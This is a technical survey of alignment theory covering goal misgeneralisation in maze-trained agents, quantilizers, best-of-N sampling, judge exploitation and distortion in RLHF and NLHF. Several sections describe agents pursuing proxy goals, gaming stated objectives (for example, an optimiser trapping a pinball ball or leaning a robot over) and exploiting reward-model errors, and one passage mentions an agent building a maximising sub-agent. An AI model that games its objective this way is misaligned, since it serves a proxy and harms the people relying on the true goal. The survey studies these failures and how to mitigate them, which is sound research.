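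Forty comparisons are enough only because the method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the results. With d kinds of result, learning the weights to within ε takes at least on the order of d × log(1/ε) comparisons. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we instead assume only that more of each good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people combined can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with d.

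Language models that also read the participants' written explanations predicted their choices no more accurately than the weighted sum did. This is some evidence for the assumption, although the language models may have made poor use of the explanations.

### Learning from reactions

An agent may have nobody to question in advance, but may still see how people react to what it does. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of Bob, who has just got married and makes either tea or coffee each evening before his wife comes home. What she would like depends on her mood, which he can't predict, and he doesn't yet know how much she likes each drink in each mood. They prove that if Bob sees both her mood and her reaction every evening, he can achieve the best competitive ratio on almost every evening in the long run, however her moods change. (The ratio here is the best that either drink guarantees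 on its own.)

On most evenings, Bob makes the drink with the best worst-case ratio according to the reactions he has seen so far. He assumes that combinations of drink and mood he hasn't tried would go well. On a small fraction of evenings, he picks a drink at random, which helps him learn about the combinations he hasn't tried.

The number of evenings needed grows only polynomially with the number of drinks and moods, but the constants are large. Suppose Bob wants to be 90 per cent sure of achieving the ratio on at least 90 per cent of evenings. With two drinks and two moods, the proof guarantees this only after about 159,000 evenings, or more than 400 years. The method may work much faster in practice, since the proof has to cover every possible sequence of moods.

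No deterministic rule can provide this guarantee. Monderer and Tennenholtz's proof uses two possible objectives, which we can describe in terms of drinks and moods:

| Drink and mood | Value under objective 1 | Value under objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea when tired | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee when tired | 30 | 10 |
| Tea when cheerful | 10 | 30 |
| Coffee when cheerful | 2 | 2 |

Under objective 1, coffee guarantees a ratio of 1/5 and tea only 1/30. Under objective 2, tea guarantees 1/10 and coffee only 1/15. If Bob's rule is deterministic, an adversary can predict his choices and make his wife tired whenever he makes tea and cheerful whenever he makes coffee. Bob sees only 1s and 2s, which are the same under both objectives, so he never learns which drink to favour. If he sometimes chooses at random, the adversary can't anticipate those choices, so he eventually sees a 10 or a 30.

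Random choices here ensure that the agent gets the information it needs, whereas in ski rental they spread the risk of a single decision. The guarantee depends on the agent seeing the rewards, so it doesn't help an agent whose mistakes go unnoticed. It also assumes that a bad evening is a small loss worth accepting in order to learn, which is reasonable for tea but not when a mistake is irreversible.

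### Training an agent to pursue the right goal

The agents discussed so far calculate their policies. Most modern agents instead learn theirs through training, which rewards them for good results in many sample situations. Even if the reward function is correct, an agent may learn to pursue a proxy goal that matches the true goal in nearly all the training situations, and then competently pursue the proxy in situations where the two differ. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

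Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study goal misgeneralization with a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner works as well as going to the cheese. A maze is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal (reaching the corner) loses more than a given amount, C, under the true goal (reaching the cheese).

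Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of situations. Because training is never perfect, the theorem assumes that the resulting policy's average is within ε of the best possible. If the proportion of distinguishing mazes is at most ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere. For example, if values run from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of training mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which is allowed when ε is 0.01. If 90 per cent of mazes are distinguishing in deployment and C is 0.5, the same mouse can lose more than 0.45.

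The second theorem concerns training that minimises the largest regret over all mazes. If the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy takes the best route to the cheese in every maze, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore on average over any mix of mazes. The designers don't need to know what the proxy goal is or which mazes are distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every mix is within ε of minimax regret.

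Minimax regret gives a strong guarantee here because the objective is known and the agent can see its situation. If the agent can't see everything relevant, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee weakens. Suppose fog hides the cheese in some mazes, so that the mouse's largest regret is at least 0.3 whatever it does. Minimising the largest regret then provides no incentive to reduce regret below 0.3 in clear mazes, and the mouse may ignore the cheese there if its regret for doing so is at most 0.3. Similarly, an agent that can't tell a sea-lover from a walker has a minimax regret of about 2.22, so training that comes within 0.01 of the minimum guarantees only a regret of at most about 2.23.

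### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with regret-based training on three tasks. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training mazes, so an agent could learn to value keys for their own sake.

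In regret-based training, an adversary keeps a stock of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret, and the mouse practises on them. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, the mazes where this matters have high regret and fill the stock. A stronger version, ACCEL, also makes small changes to these mazes to produce similar ones.

With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the proxy goal in the corner and key tasks unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the dish task, about 1 per cent was enough. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent, and some at less. ACCEL, when given exact regret figures, succeeded on all three tasks at every proportion tested, down to 1 maze in 100,000.

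Regret-based training took up to twice as long to run, but extra training time doesn't explain the difference. In the dish task, ordinary training over 1.5 billion steps still did worse at the lowest proportions than most regret-based methods did in 200 million steps.

The experiments made the proxy goal unusually easy to learn, because the mouse's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When both appeared once, all the methods were fairly robust, including ordinary training. The failure rates therefore don't predict how often other agents will learn the wrong goal, but regret-based training had a clear advantage when the input strongly favored the proxy goal.

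Maximin training failed because its adversary selects mazes where the mouse scores badly, and the simplest way to make the mouse score badly is to wall off the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the mazes it selected were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of the available mazes with cheese in the corner. The mouse learned almost nothing from them and did badly even in ordinary mazes. Training on regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable maze has zero regret.

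### Where regret-based training failed

The second theorem shows that minimax-regret policies don't misgeneralise, but training sometimes failed to find one. One reason was that the adversary could only select from mazes it had come across. It often had too few distinguishing mazes when they were very rare, and it usually couldn't create any when the original mix had none. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese solved this, even when there were no distinguishing mazes in the original mix. But the designers have to give the adversary the right kind of change, and they may not think of it when the proxy goal is less obvious.

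The other reason was that regret is hard to measure, because it depends on the best achievable score in each maze. The practical method estimated this from the highest score the mouse had achieved there. In the key task, the mouse rarely scored well by chance in distinguishing mazes, so the method underestimated the best achievable score and the adversary neglected those mazes. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. The exact figures came from a program that compared 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each maze, which is feasible only because the task is so simple. A trained agent's competitive ratio would be just as hard to measure, because it also depends on the best achievable value.

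The most important limitation is that Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume training rewards the true goal reliably in distinguishing situations. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these cases. In the corner task, the mouse received a reward for reaching the cheese, wherever it was. If the designers had instead rewarded reaching the corner, the reward would have looked just as good in nearly all the training mazes. The adversary would then have selected mazes where the mouse failed to reach the corner, and training would have made the mouse better at ignoring the cheese.

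Regret-based training therefore helps an agent learn the objective its designers supply, but it cannot reveal that they supplied the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest later methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare situations. The two uses of an adversary could be combined by having it search for situations where the candidate reward functions differ most over the agent's behaviour, so that people could judge those situations directly. Regan and Boutilier's results suggest this might take relatively few questions. However, the questions would concern unusual situations, where people's answers may be least reliable, and would not uncover a concern missing from all the candidate reward functions.

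## Can harms missing from the stated objective be bounded?

An agent can limit a harm that nobody thought to mention by copying behaviour in which that harm is rare. For example, if people have planned days out for years and seldom hurt anyone, an agent that copied them exactly would hurt people just as seldom. If the agent instead makes each action at most ten times as likely as they do, it can cause at most ten times as much harm.

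Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based an agent design called the quantilizer on this idea. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, compares the quantilizer to a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises its objective.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

A quantilizer chooses actions using a stated objective, a fraction q and a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a careful person would take each one. It ranks the actions by the stated objective and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of D's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 1, it imitates the careful person. As q approaches 0, it always takes the highest-scoring action that the person might take.

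Suppose an agent with q = 0.1 chooses among four outings:

| Outing | Stated score | Probability under D | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Museum | 2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Lake | 3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Glacier | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The top tenth of D consists of all the glacier trips and a third of the lake trips. The agent's average score is 6.5, compared with 2.05 for the people it copies and 10 for an agent that always goes to the glacier.

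Keeping a fraction q of D and scaling it up to a total of 1 multiplies each probability by at most 1/q. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution and c is any hidden cost that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The average hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times its average under D. This is a competitive ratio for costs, with trusted behaviour as the benchmark instead of a clairvoyant agent. Because this benchmark is weaker, the factor doesn't depend on the number of states, actions or steps, even though the candidate set contains every non-negative cost function. The ratios for an agent that learns nothing did depend on them. The bound limits only how much harm the agent does, so an agent can satisfy it without doing any good.

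If a harm has a one in a million probability under D, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 causes it with probability at most one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if every harmful action scores in the top hundredth. If the harm is unrelated to the score, its probability stays at one in a million, and if all the harmful actions score below the top hundredth, it falls to zero. An agent that maximises the score has no such limit, and causes the harm every time if a harmful action scores highest.

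### Why no other policy does better

Suppose we know only that the hidden harm is never negative and averages at most k under D. The quantilizer's average hidden harm is then at most k/q. Taylor proved that no other policy with this worst-case limit has a higher average score on the stated objective.

The proof has two steps. First, if a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and the policy would exceed the limit. Every policy within the limit must therefore give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. Second, the highest average score under these caps comes from giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. In the example, the glacier's cap is 0.5, and the lake gets the remaining half.

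Giving the agent a bonus for resembling people does not limit hidden harm in the same way. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) argues that an agent maximising a weighted sum of the score and such a bonus may settle on a single action. If the range of actions is continuous, each action has probability zero under D, so the possible hidden harm is unlimited.

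The best q depends on k. If the true value of an outing is its stated score minus its hidden harm, a quantilizer guarantees an average true value of at least its average stated score minus k/q. In the example, always going to the glacier gives the best guarantee if k is below 0.35. The best q is 0.2 for k between 0.35 and 0.55, and 0.5 for k between 0.55 and 1.05. Above 1.05, the agent should imitate trusted people. The stated objective contains no information about k, so somebody has to estimate how much unrecorded harm trusted people do.

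### When the objective leaves out something good

An incomplete objective may also leave out benefits. Carey writes the true value of an action as the stated score plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative, and assumes only that the hidden reward averages at least −k under D. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on the range of possible hidden rewards. The last column applies this to the four outings, with k = 0.4 and c = 5.

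| Hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never positive | Quantilize, with q chosen to suit k | Quantilizer's average score − k/q | 2.75 |
| Never negative | Optimise | Highest score | 10 |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Optimise or imitate, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − c, or average score under D − k | 5 |
| No limit in either direction | Imitate | Average score under D − k | 1.65 |

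When hidden rewards are never negative, the stated score can only underestimate an action's value, so the agent loses nothing by treating the score as the true value. When hidden rewards are at least −c, the worst case for a quantilizer with q below 1 is that every action it might take has a hidden reward of −c, while the actions it has ruled out have hidden benefits large enough to keep the average under D at −k. Since the agent loses c anyway, it might as well take the action with the highest score. An imitator also gets those benefits, but imitating is better only if c is large.

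When hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, any departure from D can be disastrous. If the agent takes one action more often than D does, it must take another less often. A huge hidden harm from the first and a matching benefit from the second can cancel out under D but not under the agent's policy. Suppose a surgeon's risky operations save many more patients than they kill, and an agent ranks the operations by how quickly they end. The agent could drop the operations that save lives and perform the fatal ones up to 1/q times as often. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

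Even small hidden benefits can remove the advantage of quantilizing. If hidden benefits are at most c, a designer can add c to every stated score and treat the hidden part as a cost again, but this raises the average cost under D from k to k + c. In the example with k = 0.4, allowing for a hidden benefit of up to 1 raises the average cost to 1.4, which is above 1.05, so the agent should imitate. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the stated objective includes nearly all the good an action might do and omits mostly harms.

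### Repeated decisions

Suppose an agent decides every hour whether to give a patient another dose of a painkiller. A trusted nurse gives a dose one time in ten, independently each hour, and ten doses in a row are fatal. The chance that the nurse gives all ten in any given ten hours is one in ten billion. If the agent's objective counts only pain relief, giving a dose always ranks above withholding it. With q = 0.1, the agent samples from the top tenth of the nurse's distribution, which contains only the choice to give a dose, so it gives one every hour and the patient dies.

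Each decision stays within its factor of 10, but the factors multiply, so the bound is 10^10 over ten decisions and (1/q)^n over n decisions. If the hidden cost of a series of decisions is just the sum of separate costs, and no decision affects the circumstances of later ones, the total is still at most 1/q times the trusted total. The painkiller case doesn't meet these conditions, because all the harm comes from the combination. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games as one of the design's open problems.

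The agent can avoid this by ranking whole sequences of decisions and applying q once. With q = 0.1, the probability of ten doses in a row is then at most one in a billion. This lowers the stated score, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, each with a score uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under D. If it applies q = 0.02 to each decision separately, its total score averages 1.98, and hidden harm may grow by a factor of 2,500. Applying q once to the pair lowers the average to 1.87 and the factor to 50.

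It also helps if the trusted distribution depends on the patient's history. A real nurse would hardly ever give a fourth dose in a row, so an agent that compares itself with what the nurse would do after three doses would hardly ever give one either. But this works only if people recognise the danger as it builds up.

In an MDP where each action in each state has its own hidden cost, the agent can also limit its occupancy measure. If it takes each action in each state at most 1/q times as often as the trusted policy does, its expected hidden cost over the whole episode is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. A linear program can find the highest-scoring policy within these limits. The painkiller example fits this model only if the state records how many doses the patient has recently had.

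### What the trusted distribution already contains

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe D is. If a harm has a probability of one in a thousand under D, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 may cause it every time. Rare catastrophes can also account for most of the average harm. A disaster that does 100 million units of harm and has a probability of one in a million under D adds 100 units to the average, and q = 1/100 allows this to rise to 10,000.

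These probabilities are hard to check. Even if three million sampled actions caused no harm, we could be only about 95 per cent confident that the probability of harm is below one in a million. In practice, D is also usually a model trained on people's behaviour. If a harmful action is ten times as likely under the model as it is among real people, the limit relative to those people becomes 10/q. A system that makes a million decisions a day, each with a one in ten thousand chance of harm, still causes about 100 harms a day.

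The bound is weakest on hard tasks, where an agent might be most useful. Suppose a careful researcher would find the solution to a hard problem once in a billion attempts. If the stated objective ranks the solution first, an agent with q = 10^(−9) finds it every time, but the bound then allows any harm with a probability of at least 10^(−9) under D to become certain too. Easier tasks need less selection, so the bound remains useful for them. A designer can also improve D, for example by using only the behaviour of experts, which makes good solutions more likely without changing q.

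According to MIRI, one advantage of a well-chosen D is that it protects against a wide range of drastic strategies without anyone having to list them. For example, an agent looking for merely adequate results might achieve them by building a second agent that maximises the objective. If trusted people hardly ever do this, a quantilizer can do it at most 1/q times as often as they do.

### Bits of output

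One objection is that a quantilizer amounts to an optimiser restricted to log2(1/q) bits of output, or about 6.6 bits for q = 1/100. An optimiser searching a long list of random actions drawn from D typically has to examine about 1/q actions to find one in the top fraction q, and it needs about log2(1/q) bits to specify its choice. Conversely, a quantilizer that chooses among all n-bit messages with q = 2^(−n) always picks the best message, as an optimiser would. Critics conclude that quantilizing is no safer than restricting an AI system's output, which they consider inadequate because even a short message can do great harm.

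However, the equivalence concerns only the stated score and holds only up to a constant number of extra bits. Each extra bit doubles the allowed hidden harm, so ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand. The second half of the argument also replaces trusted people's behaviour with a random choice among messages. A short command that starts a dangerous program may be fairly common among random short messages, but a careful person would almost never send it. The objection therefore shows that a moderate q doesn't make an agent safe if D is badly chosen, but it doesn't undermine the bound when the harm is rare under D.

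### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which maximising the stated objective leads to undesirable behaviour. In Mountain Car, the player should reach a finish line as fast as possible, but the stated objective rewards being far to the right, so an optimising agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, a simulated robot should move forward without falling, but the stated objective rewards leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned over and fell. In Video Pinball, the optimiser kept scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic that Carey's true objective penalises.

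The trusted distribution came from people playing the games, who made 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate only the attempts that scored highest on the stated objective, with q as low as 0.01.

The quantilizers achieved more of the true objective than the optimisers in all three games, but they did not always beat an agent that imitated all the attempts. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with larger q did hardly any better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse.

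These results don't follow the theory closely. Quantilizing has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three games where the hidden reward is never positive. Carey points out that the agents had only samples of human play and learned to imitate them imperfectly. The amount of data may also matter, since q = 0.01 leaves about 38 attempts to learn from in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball. The experiments support quantilizing as an alternative to unrestricted optimisation but give little evidence that it improves on imitation.

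### Best-of-N sampling

*Quantilization*, a reference page on the AI safety and rationality forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-N sampling, a common way of using language models, has the same bound. A reference model writes N responses, and the system returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. The system can return a response only if it is among those N, and the probability of that is at most N times the response's probability under the reference model. Best-of-100 therefore limits hidden harm by the same factor as a quantilizer with q = 1/100.

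Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 1/10 can each make a response at most 10 times as likely as it is under the reference model, but the quantilizer chooses slightly better responses. The reward model ranks the quantilizer's response above a fresh one from the reference model 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent for best-of-10. With best-of-N, the factor multiplies across messages, so an assistant that uses best-of-10 for each of ten successive messages could make a particular conversation 10^10 times as likely.

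Training usually uses a different restriction, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model departs from the reference model on average. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.2 bits for N = 100. But a small KL divergence doesn't limit how much more likely any single response becomes. A policy could choose a one-in-a-million response 30 per cent of the time with a divergence of 5.1 bits, whereas best-of-100 would choose it at most one time in ten thousand.

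*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the policy that a KL penalty produces. This policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's predicted reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.05, the factor could be as high as e^20, or about 485 million.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N sampling can get worse as N grows. They assume that the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε over the reference model's responses. Drawing more responses makes it more likely that one of them is good, but also that the system picks one whose reward is overestimated. The loss from this can grow like ε√N. If ε is 0.01, that is 0.1 for N = 100 and 1 for N = 10,000, ignoring constants. In their tests on mathematical word problems, accuracy first rose with N and then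 fell.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, limits how far the system departs from the reference model, and sets that limit separately from N, the number of responses the system draws. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as N increases. With the best settings, its guaranteed loss is of order ε, which no method can improve on under the same assumptions. In some cases, best-of-N can't do better than order ε^(2/3), which is 0.01 when ε is 0.001.

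*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Sriraman and Block (2026), derives what is in effect a quantilizer. The objective is predicted reward minus a penalty for making responses more than M times as likely as under the reference model. With a suitable penalty, the best policy samples from the top 1/M of the reference model's responses. In practice, the system draws N responses and picks one at random from the best N/M. With M = 100 and N = 1,000, it picks from the best ten. Drawing more responses approximates the quantilizer more closely, but no response becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the reference model.

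Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, meaning how often people (or another source of true preferences) would prefer the system's response to one from the reference model. If the reward model misjudges a fraction ε of comparisons between typical responses, the loss in win rate relative to any chosen rival is at most of order

M · ε + (how far the rival exceeds the limit M) + 1/N

The middle term is the average amount by which the rival's probabilities exceed M times the reference model's. A larger M lets the system match rivals that depart further from the reference model, but it increases the loss from errors. They prove that no method restricted to drawing and scoring responses can avoid this trade-off, so the bound is tight apart from constants and the 1/N term. They also show that ordinary best-of-N is nearly as good if N is chosen well.

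Win rate counts a catastrophic response as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one, so a good win rate is weak evidence about rare, serious harms. The limit of M on each response's probability covers such harms, provided they are rare enough under the reference model.

### Checking the rare responses

People can try to correct the reward model before an agent optimises it, but checking typical responses may miss the important errors. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study a system that people train against an automated judge after checking some of the judge's ratings. They prove that the loss from the remaining errors is at most proportional to the judge's average squared error on the checked responses (after subtracting any constant bias), multiplied by a density ratio. The density ratio is the largest factor by which training could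 make any response more likely than it is among the checked ones.

Envelope sampling checks each response in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible trained model would give it. This makes the largest possible ratio as small as it can be.

In the simplest example, a model nearly always gives a good response, but it can also give bad responses that the judge overrates. Suppose there are 100 of these bad responses, with a combined probability of one in a thousand. If people check about 71,000 responses sampled in the ordinary way, there is still at least a 95 per cent chance that they will miss enough of the bad ones for strong optimisation to make the system give bad responses almost every time. With envelope sampling, about 1,500 checks are enough to find all 100 with 95 per cent probability.

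Envelope sampling also reduced the exploitation of judges' errors in experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, but checking ordinary responses did not. To calculate which responses to check, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward is close to the judge's rating. They acknowledge that this usually can't be verified. A harm that the judge rates very wrongly could violate this assumption, and people would also have to recognise the harm when they saw it.

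## How much is lost when the objective is learned from people's comparisons?

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. People find this easier than scoring each response, but a comparison shows only which response someone prefers, not how strongly. When an agent serves many people, the strength matters because a response that a few people badly need can do more good than one that most people slightly prefer.

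### Votes hide how much people care

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) studied the same problem in elections in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*. In their model, voters have an exact utility for every candidate but submit only a ranking. A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's average utility to that of the rule's choice, over all utilities that fit the rankings. This is the reciprocal of a competitive ratio whose clairvoyant benchmark is a rule that knows everyone's utilities.

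Suppose half of a group ranks the coast above the mountains, and the other half does the opposite. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, because otherwise one voter could outweigh the rest and the distortion could be infinite. If the rule picks the coast, then in the worst case its supporters value both places at 1/2, while the others value the mountains at 1 and the coast at 0. The coast then averages 1/4 and the mountains 3/4, so the distortion is 3. Tossing a coin gives an expected average of 1/2 whatever the utilities are, and neither place can average more than 3/4, so the distortion falls to 1.5.

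With more options, even randomised rules lose a lot. Suppose there are 100 places to visit and ten equal groups of voters, each with a different favourite. Any rule must give at least one of the ten favourites a probability of 1/10 or less. That group's members might value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, while all the other voters value every place equally at 1/100. That favourite then has an average value of 0.109, and every other place 0.009. The rule averages at most 0.019, so its distortion is at least 5.7. With 10,000 places and 100 groups, the same construction gives a lower bound of about 51.

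In general, the distortion of randomised rules grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of options. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) report in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that for some rules it grows no faster than √m. They also prove that there is always a worst case like the one in the example, where each voter values some number of top-ranked options equally and the rest at nothing. Distortion may be lower for actual rankings, and the paper's linear program finds the best randomised choice for any given set of rankings and its distortion.

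Stronger assumptions can stop the distortion from growing with the number of candidates. If each voter's cost for a candidate is a distance, as on a map of political positions, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of 3 for any number of candidates. According to *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026), the best randomised rule has a distortion between 2.1126 and 2.1248. But distances model many tastes poorly. Under this assumption, if one person likes two responses and a second person likes one of them, the second person must also be fairly close to the other response.

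### Learning from noisy choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model on comparisons. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, designers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response x a score r(x). They choose the scores so that σ(r(x) − r(y)) is as close as possible to the proportion of people who choose x over y, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Under this formula, x has an even chance of being chosen when the scores are equal and is almost certain to be chosen when its score is much higher. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. The designers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a reference model.

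RLHF fits a score to each response as if everyone's choices were the noisy choices of one person. When people disagree, no such person exists, and fitting the scores amounts to applying a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the fitted scores, RLHF ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning the share of comparisons each response wins against randomly drawn rivals.

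In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much utility can be lost by learning from comparisons. In their model, each user has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, for the responses to one prompt. A user with utilities u chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. A training method receives comparisons from an unlimited number of users and must choose a policy within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility of any such policy to the average utility of the policy it chooses. Because the number of users is unlimited, distortion excludes any loss from having too little data.

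Noise in people's choices makes their comparisons more informative. A person who barely prefers x to y chooses y almost half the time, whereas a person who strongly prefers x hardly ever does. If designers could ask the same person the same question many times, they could infer the strength of the preference from how often that person chose y. When each person answers only once, designers see only the average of the answers across the population.

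That average would still be enough if the probability of choosing x rose linearly with the utility difference, because the win rate would then give the difference in average utility. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the utility difference grows, so strong preferences count for less than they should. With β = 4.6, a difference of 0.1 raises the probability of choosing the better response from 50 to 61 per cent, while a difference of 1 raises it only to 99 per cent.

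### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) treats training as a game between two policies and uses no scores. Each policy produces a response, and a random person picks the one they prefer. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against every rival.

If policies can randomise, there is always one that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so every response loses to another. But a policy that picks each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival. Voting theorists call the rule that selects such a policy maximal lotteries. In practice, designers approximate it by training a language model against versions of itself.

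Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound on NLHF's distortion by replacing the Bradley–Terry curve with straight lines. Let s be the curve's slope at zero, which is β/4. Let c be σ(β) − 1/2, which is the slope of the straight line joining the points for differences of 0 and 1. For positive differences, the curve lies below the line with slope s and above the line with slope c, and for negative differences it is the other way round. Since utilities are never negative, in both cases

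P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ s · u(x) − c · u(y)

The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality also holds for averages over people and over randomly chosen responses. Let x come from the NLHF policy and y from the best allowed policy. The NLHF policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is at least 0. Writing U for average utility,

0 ≤ s · U(NLHF) − c · U(best)

The distortion, U(best)/U(NLHF), is therefore at most

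s/c = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues give the example of people who choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1 per cent of the time. In that case β is ln 99, or about 4.6, and the factor is about 2.34, so the NLHF policy achieves at least 43 per cent of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve. The table gives the factor for other values of β, and the range their bounds imply for RLHF when the policy doesn't have to stay close to the reference model.

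| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | β | NLHF's distortion | RLHF's distortion, no closeness limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.14 to 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 to 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 to 12.0 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 4.61 | 7.28 to 21.2 |

These factors grow with β, and for large β the NLHF factor is close to β/2. They don't grow with the number of options, as distortion in ordinary elections does.

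*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example that helps explain why more reliable choices can increase the loss, in which most people slightly prefer one response and a minority strongly prefers another. In the setting of Gölz and colleagues, suppose that β is 10 and that 70 per cent of people value the first response at 0.1 and the second at 0, while the other 30 per cent value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The first response wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so both RLHF and NLHF choose it, even though its average value is 0.07 and the second's is 0.3, which is 4.3 times as much. With a lower β, the majority would choose almost at random, and the minority's preference would decide the result.

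However, a low β makes each answer less informative, so designers need many more answers to estimate the win rates accurately enough. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the assumed β sets the scale of a person's utilities, so designers who give everyone the same β are assuming a common unit of value. The bound also requires a zero point for each person, because its proof relies on nonnegative utilities.

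### Populations that comparisons cannot tell apart

If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee lower distortion than NLHF, because very different populations can produce the same answers. Similarly, one person's behaviour can fit opposite objectives.

Suppose β is 4.6 and there are 100 responses, one special and 99 ordinary. The special response has a value of 1 for 19 per cent of people and 0 for the other 81 per cent. Each ordinary response has a value of 0 for that minority and 0.1 for the majority. When people compare two ordinary responses, nobody has a preference, so the result is even. When they compare the special response with an ordinary one, the minority chooses the special one 99 per cent of the time and the majority chooses it 39 per cent of the time, so the result is again even.

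If every comparison comes out even, no method can identify the special response. Any method gives at least one of the 100 responses a probability of 1 per cent or less, and that response may be the special one. In that case, the special response averages 0.19 and the method about 0.08, a factor of roughly 2.3. Gölz and colleagues prove that this factor approaches the NLHF bound as the number of responses grows and the benefit to the majority shrinks, so the bound is tight.

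Asking each person two questions could help. If people's answers depend only on their utilities and independent noise, someone who compares the special response with two ordinary ones will choose it both times with probability 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary response. But RLHF and NLHF use only overall win rates, so they don't capture this difference. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for any number of questions per person, the same lower bound applies to every method that hardly ever chooses a response that loses to all the others, including RLHF and NLHF.

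Halpern and colleagues report that, under some further assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify every type of person in the population and how common each type is. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

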